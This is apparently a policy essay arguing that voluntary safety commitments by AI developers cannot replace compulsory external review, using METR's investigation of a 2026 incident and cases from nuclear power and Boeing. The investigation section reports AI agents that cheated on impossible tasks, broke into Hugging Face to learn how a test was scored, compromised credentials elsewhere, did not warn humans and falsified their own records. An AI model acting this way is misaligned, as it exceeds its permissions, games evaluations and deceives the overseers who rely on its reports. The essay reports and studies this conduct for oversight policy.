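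OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't excuse falling short of Altman's promise. If OpenAI thought Slack was too sensitive for outsiders to read, it could have promised something narrower in September.

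Mowshowitz is right both to welcome the programme and to object that it falls short of the pledge. Altman may still keep his pledge, since Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. For now, OpenAI presents the programme as a way to meet the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, does not mention the stronger pledge.

Anthropic's pledge set a similar standard. In November METR published a report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI. An outside reviewer was therefore able to publish work on Anthropic that raised such concerns, but this one report does not show that the company gave evaluators the same access as an employee.

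### Secrets and security

A reviewer with copies of a model's weights or training methods is another target for thieves. Reviewers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a machine-learning paper, treats this as a problem of mutual privacy and considers using cryptography or special hardware, which might let evaluators test a model without either side revealing everything. Working on site with the company's devices, as OpenAI's assessors do, protects the developer more simply but does little to hide the evaluators' methods.

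Outside testers can also cause accidents. OpenAI describes a hacking test run by the security company Irregular, in which models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access. Irregular had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the target happened to share its name with a real website, which a model then broke into. This is a good reason to require secure facilities from anyone who tests a model's hacking ability, but it doesn't justify leaving the testing to developers, since the worst known failure of this kind happened inside OpenAI.

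### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI did not find out on its own soon enough that its models had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first signs of trouble before the company realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI found that its agents had also compromised login details on four other platforms.

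When an attack harms another company, that company can investigate and complain. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have known until OpenAI or one of its employees told them.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack and agreed to an outside investigation by METR, which produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose chats with OpenAI staff later featured in the company's dismissal of three researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

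The 29 July agreement set seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why. METR had proposed six similar questions in an earlier article, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300, which they estimate covered over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

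OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, which METR says substantially deepened its understanding. The visits also show how misleading a short review can be. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have had to rely on a much smaller selection made by the company they were investigating.

METR's main findings concerned the agents' behaviour:

- OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
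- Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.
- Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.
- A search for agents that tried to warn a person found between three and six that briefly considered it. None did.
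- An unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested before its release, ran most or all of the rest.

The investigators could not determine how this behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement did not cover those questions, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of the company's response. METR also could not run further tests on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the attack.

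Many transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out. METR also found that agents had put false entries in their own records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious.

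METR could describe the terms of its work freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marks. One marked passage concerned how the main model was trained and used, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

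METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. In an unusually honest footnote to their report, its investigators write that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment removes the motive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but a reviewer who needs a company's permission to return could still lose access over a harsh report.

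METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent", while Casar complained that OpenAI had chosen and supervised its own investigators. Both are partly right, because the report is detailed and often unflattering about the agents but barely examines the people who ran the tests. The public would know much less without it, but it could not determine whether managers had ignored warnings, or whether the company should have stopped the tests after its security systems had twice issued alerts.

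METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. It accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months. By May 2026 it had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, so a company would have to reserve full investigations for the most serious incidents.

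The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, can get this kind of access without an invitation. It chooses what to investigate and can subpoena evidence. Aircraft makers and airlines supply technical experts because the board needs their knowledge, but they do not write its analysis or approve its reports. The board can make recommendations but cannot ground aircraft or fine anyone. A similar body for AI could have asked OpenAI's managers why the tests continued after the two alarms.

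## The argument that voluntary commitments can replace external review

Creating an investigator with the transportation safety board's powers would require a new federal law, and President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with technology executives, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as declaring the job done.

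Both remarks come close to the substitution claim, the view that voluntary commitments and internal structures make compulsory external review unnecessary. Neither man gave a full argument for it, but it is possible to build a good one from five premises:

1. Developers know their models better than anyone else does.
2. They have the most to lose from a disaster.
3. Their internal bodies can stop a dangerous release.
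4. Outsiders can see enough for a company's reputation to suffer if it breaks a promise.
5. Compulsory review would be slow, leak secrets or test for the wrong things.

If the first four are true, developers have the knowledge, motive and means to be careful, and they face consequences when they are not. If the fifth is also true, a regulator would probably make matters worse.

The companies themselves have not argued that voluntary commitments can replace external review. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law states that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal line by line and notes that it would also override state laws on the same risks, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to ask for it. Even so, the lack of support from the companies that would be spared review counts against the argument.

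### What developers know and what they could lose

Developers know their models best in most respects. Their staff have watched a model through months of training and remember which tests gave odd results. Duball reports that Trump made a similar point, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Khan, who does not defend self-regulation, accepts that the government lacks the access, methods and staff to evaluate frontier models alone.

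But the companies lack some of the relevant knowledge. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires partly classified information, and OpenAI's proposal lists classified intelligence among the assets "no private company can replicate". Developers can also be slow to learn what their own models are doing, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face attack.

Companies can bring in government experts when they need them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2024, and a defender of voluntary commitments could cite this in their favour. But an external reviewer can bring in a company's engineers just as easily, as air accident investigators do. The developers' knowledge justifies involving them in a review, but not letting them run it alone.

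Developers also have a lot to lose. California and a group of private plaintiffs are each suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose a company of that size could spend $5 billion on a precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The precaution would prevent an average of $10 billion in damage, twice what it costs. But the disaster could cost the company's owners at most $1.4 trillion, so the precaution would save them only $1.4 billion on average. They would do better financially to skip it. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant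 cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

Executives have more than financial reasons to avoid a disaster, since they and their families would have to live through it too. Dario Amodei, for example, often speaks about the risks. But this motive works badly when developers disagree about the danger. If five companies each estimate it honestly, the one with the lowest estimate will probably release first, and the other four will then feel pressure to follow. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation partly because he thinks this race leads to unsafe decisions that harm the public.

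### Whether internal bodies can stop a release

Internal bodies have sometimes slowed a model down. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays, according to its chair, and the company slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026. A committee can also act within hours on a matter that might take a court months.

The main weakness of internal oversight bodies is that a company creates them and can usually weaken them. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days. An internal committee also cannot stop a dangerous test if it does not know about it.

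OpenAI's committee has been harder to remove since 2025 because California can go to court over it. This is evidence for internal bodies backed by legal authority, whereas the argument for relying on voluntary commitments is that companies can do without that authority.

### The chance of discovery

A company's reputation suffers only if people find out what it did. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by breaking a safety promise, perhaps by skipping a month of tests to launch before a rival, but would lose 300 in fines, customers and staff if outsiders discovered the breach. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the developer's average gain from the breach is 100 − 300*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below one third.

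| Chance of discovery | Average loss from discovery | Average result of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Gain of 70 |
| 33⅓% | 100 | Nothing gained or lost |
| 50% | 150 | Loss of 50 |

Now suppose that fines account for 220 of the 300 and damage to the company's reputation for only 80. Without the fines, the breach brings in 100 − 80*p*, which is more than zero even if discovery is certain, so more openness does not make the breach unprofitable.

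Lawmakers can also raise a fine to make up for a low chance of discovery, which nobody can do with customers' anger. If that chance is 10 percent, a total loss of more than 1,000 would deter the breach.

The effect of a damaged reputation on an AI company is hard to measure, but the events of September 2026 suggest that a company can withstand it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nine days after the poll closed, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation. Investors might have offered even more if OpenAI's models had not attacked other companies, and recruits or officials may be less forgiving than investors. Still, this very public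 failure did not stop OpenAI from seeking money on those terms.

Outsiders often learn of incidents only because a victim or an investigator reports them. Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept quiet about another incident, involving a German-language wiki, for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers and is arguing against the company, but the order of events is on record. Accidents differ from broken promises, but a skipped test is probably even harder to discover because it has no victim to complain.

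The public learned about the rushed testing of GPT-4o from employees, so defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that breaches are more likely to be discovered than it seems. But a company has considerable influence over whether its employees talk, through their contracts and its decisions about whom to dismiss.

A more basic problem with relying on reputation is that external review is one of the main ways to raise the chance that a breach is discovered. If an auditor raises that chance from 10 to 50 percent, the breach in the example goes from a gain of 70 to a loss of 50. Reputation is therefore a much weaker safeguard without external review.

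### Two companies with the same committees

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have published the same framework. Each has a board safety committee of distinguished outsiders and a head of safety with a written right to stop a release. Before every launch, Alder spends six weeks running the tests in its framework. Birch skips the tests, and a manager fills in the report with lightly edited results from the previous model. What could an outsider observe to tell the two apart?

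The documents would not help an outsider tell the two companies apart, because both publish a framework and a tidy report. Trying out the models would not help much either, since a harmless model behaves the same whether or not anyone tested it. Alder might launch its models later, but companies delay products for many reasons. If a senator wrote to Birch's committee, its members could reply in good faith that they had reviewed the test results, because they would not know where the results came from.

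An outsider who waited five years for accidents would probably learn little about which company is safer. Suppose Birch's habits raise the yearly chance of a serious public accident from Alder's 1 percent to 3 percent. After five years, Alder has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and Birch has an 86 percent chance. An observer who picked one of the companies at random and found that it had a clean record could be only about 53 percent sure that it was Alder, which is slightly better than a coin toss.

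To do better, the observer would need to see when the tests ran, how much computing power they used and what the raw results were. The observer would also want to repeat a few tests and talk to the people who ran them. All of this is possible only with access that the company controls.

Alder has a good reason to offer that access: it wants credit for its six weeks of work. If it invites an auditor and Birch refuses, people will suspect that Birch has something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that every seller can end up disclosing what it knows in this way, because buyers assume the worst about silence. On this view, review spreads without any law, which a defender of the substitution claim could welcome.

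The argument fails if Birch can hire a lenient auditor. The economists' result depends on verifiable disclosures, and an audit of unknown quality is hard to verify. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise of an independent assessment "with vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Birch could ask its auditor to confirm that the committee meets regularly and that the framework is on the website. Both facts are true, so the auditor could report favourably without lying. Outsiders would then see two companies with the same committees, promises and clean audits.

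A common audit standard would make Birch's trick harder if it set a minimum scope that required every audit to check whether the tests took place. Private bodies can write such standards too. Desai describes a new private scheme that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents every three months. But a private standard binds only the companies that choose it, so Birch would avoid it by choosing a different one.

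### Whether compulsory review would be worse

The case against compulsory review is stronger than supporters of such review often admit. Khan argues that much of what a federal system would need does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents it covered. A hurried regulator could write poor tests into law, and developers would then train their models to pass them. Each additional person with access to a model could also leak its secrets.

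But a shortage of good measurements is just as much of a problem for internal review. If nobody can measure loss of control, a company's own safety committee is also guessing when it approves a model. And some of the most useful checks need no new science. For example, an inspector could check Birch's computer logs to see whether it had run its tests.

How much delay a regulator causes depends on how the law is written. OpenAI's proposal includes a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. A slow evaluator would therefore cause no delay but also provide no protection, which is why Khan argues that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's staffing. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a much tougher system, which would resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration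 (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and would let the government block or reverse a release. Under such a law, a slow or badly informed regulator could keep a useful and safe model off the market. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker.

Defenders can fairly point out that regulators tend to be short of staff, as the EU's unit of 36 people is, but there are few frontier developers to inspect. Khan puts the number in the United States at roughly five and suggests a government team might assess them faster, and more independently, than a new private industry of assessors. The shortage of methods and staff is a good reason to start compulsory review with simple duties, such as keeping test records and letting inspectors read them, rather than to have no compulsory review.

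### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the hardest case for critics of the substitution claim, because the companies promised much of what the critics want. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks:

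1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls must also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

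The accord is a clear improvement on the White House commitments of 2023. Those mostly covered new models about to be released, while the accord's first layer covers training, so it could apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The 2023 commitments also had no auditor, and companies later published evidence of keeping only about half of them.

The accord contains no penalty, however. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The deadlines the companies added in December are not entirely firm. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

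It is also unclear who will learn what the auditors find. The companies wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in their technology, but none includes a duty to publish anything. Mark Zuckerberg said the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The White House also would not release its framework for evaluating models, though it went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

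Zuckerberg started thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before, according to a source cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A voluntary agreement needs the companies' consent, so this one was bound to reflect what they would accept. The companies may also have hoped to prevent a law, although the text allows that it "may make sense" to make the steps compulsory over time.

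Zuckerberg's company has been under a similar arrangement, with a penalty attached. In 2012 the FTC first ordered Facebook, as Meta was then called, to hire an outside privacy assessor. The accounting firm PwC, which did the assessment, reported that Facebook's controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion and tightened the order. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee of its board, and the assessor had to do its own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers said.

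The revised order therefore has much the same layers as the accord. But Facebook's first assessor missed a serious problem even under a legal order, and a public authority then punished the company and rewrote the rules for the assessor. Under the accord, nobody is responsible for catching an equally mistaken report by an auditor.

A company can also leave the accord, or dismiss its auditor, whenever it likes, so it is fair to ask whether the review is external at all. Financial auditing suggests that a review can still be external when the company has the power to dismiss the auditor. A listed American company has that power, but if it uses it, it must hire another auditor, tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days, and describe any serious disagreements about the accounts. The departing auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's version,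 and investors usually notice the change.

Nothing similar applies to AI auditors. If a developer disliked a draft report, it could end the contract, hire a friendlier firm and describe the change as routine. Leaving the accord would be more embarrassing, because the White House has publicised it heavily, but a company would seldom need to leave when it could narrow the auditor's assignment instead.

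A single report under the accord can count as external review if the auditor had good access and wrote what it thought. But as a permanent check on the company, the arrangement is closer to an internal safety structure, because it lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. It is least likely to survive when it would matter most, which is when the auditor is about to report something that could delay an important model.

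### Letting the state check the company's own system

Some scholars of regulation have looked for a middle course between trusting companies and writing detailed rules for them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a system they call *enforced self-regulation*. It works in five steps:

1. Each company writes its own safety rules, because it knows its own operations.
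2. A public regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak.
3. The company's own compliance staff do most of the day-to-day inspection.
4. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

This system allows for the argument that developers know their models best. It also partly solves the problem with internal bodies, since managers could no longer overrule the head of safety in private. The main risk is in the second step, where a regulator that knows less than the company may not realise that the rules it approves are weak.

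Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a related idea in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under *management-based regulation*, a regulator requires each company to analyse its risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan, instead of telling it which equipment to use or setting a result it must achieve, such as a limit on pollution. American meat plants, for example, must identify the points in their process where contamination could occur and monitor them.

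Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily measure the results, and frontier AI meets both conditions. There is some evidence that the approach can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states with compulsory pollution planning had cut their toxic releases by more than similar factories elsewhere, even though most of these laws did not require companies to carry out their plans.

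California's SB 53 is a form of management-based regulation, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve the developer's framework or an auditor to check that the developer follows it. OpenAI's federal proposal would add an auditor, as Illinois has done, but Khan objects that the developer would still write the framework and the public report, and decide what to leave out of the report. Ayres and Braithwaite would let a regulator reject a weak framework.

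### The nuclear operators' institute

People often cite American nuclear power as a success for self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other companies. The team watches the staff at work and grades the plant. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

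Safety improved a great deal. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much.

Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the companies cooperated because they believed another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the United States. Each therefore had a reason to worry about the worst operator. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster that turns the public against all of them. But they compete for the same customers and could gain from a rival's troubles, whereas most power companies at the time had local monopolies and could share what they knew without losing customers.

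The institute privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years in the 1980s, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. While the plant was closed and losing money, the institute sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the institute's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

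The NRC also has its own inspectors working full time at every plant, so it does not depend on the institute to find out what is happening there. The public knows less because the institute keeps its evaluations confidential. A federal appeals court also ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold some of the institute's other reports because the institute had supplied them voluntarily.

Even two layers of inspection can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. The hole had been growing for years, but neither the NRC nor the institute had caught it. External review lowers the odds of a disaster but can't rule one out.

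### Boeing and the aviation regulator

Boeing is the standard warning about letting a company check itself on the state's behalf. The FAA has always relied on aircraft makers' engineers for some of its work, because it could never employ enough specialists. It used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt directly with FAA staff. From 2009, Boeing ran an approved unit of employees it selected and managed itself. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen.

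The unit helped certify the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the change, and Boeing's pilot manuals did not mention the software. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

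On paper, the arrangement had much of what the middle positions call for, including legal penalties and a regulator that could ground any plane. But the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it relied on Boeing to point out what had changed. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were also under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

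Those who think voluntary commitments can replace external review could argue that Boeing's case counts against regulators, since review was compulsory and 346 people still died. They would be partly right, because a weak regulator can give false assurance. But the failure occurred in the part of the system where Boeing reviewed itself. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane for more than a year and a half, which no committee at Boeing had done after the first.

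Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf, and Boeing may not interfere with these employees' work or stop them from talking to the FAA. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, partly because Boeing's managers could still influence these employees' pay.

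Frontier developers have adopted the less reliable half of this system, which is review by the company's own employees. Their heads of safety, like Boeing's engineers, depend on the company for pay and promotion. But no American law requires a head of safety to tell a regulator when managers overrule a decision to stop a release.
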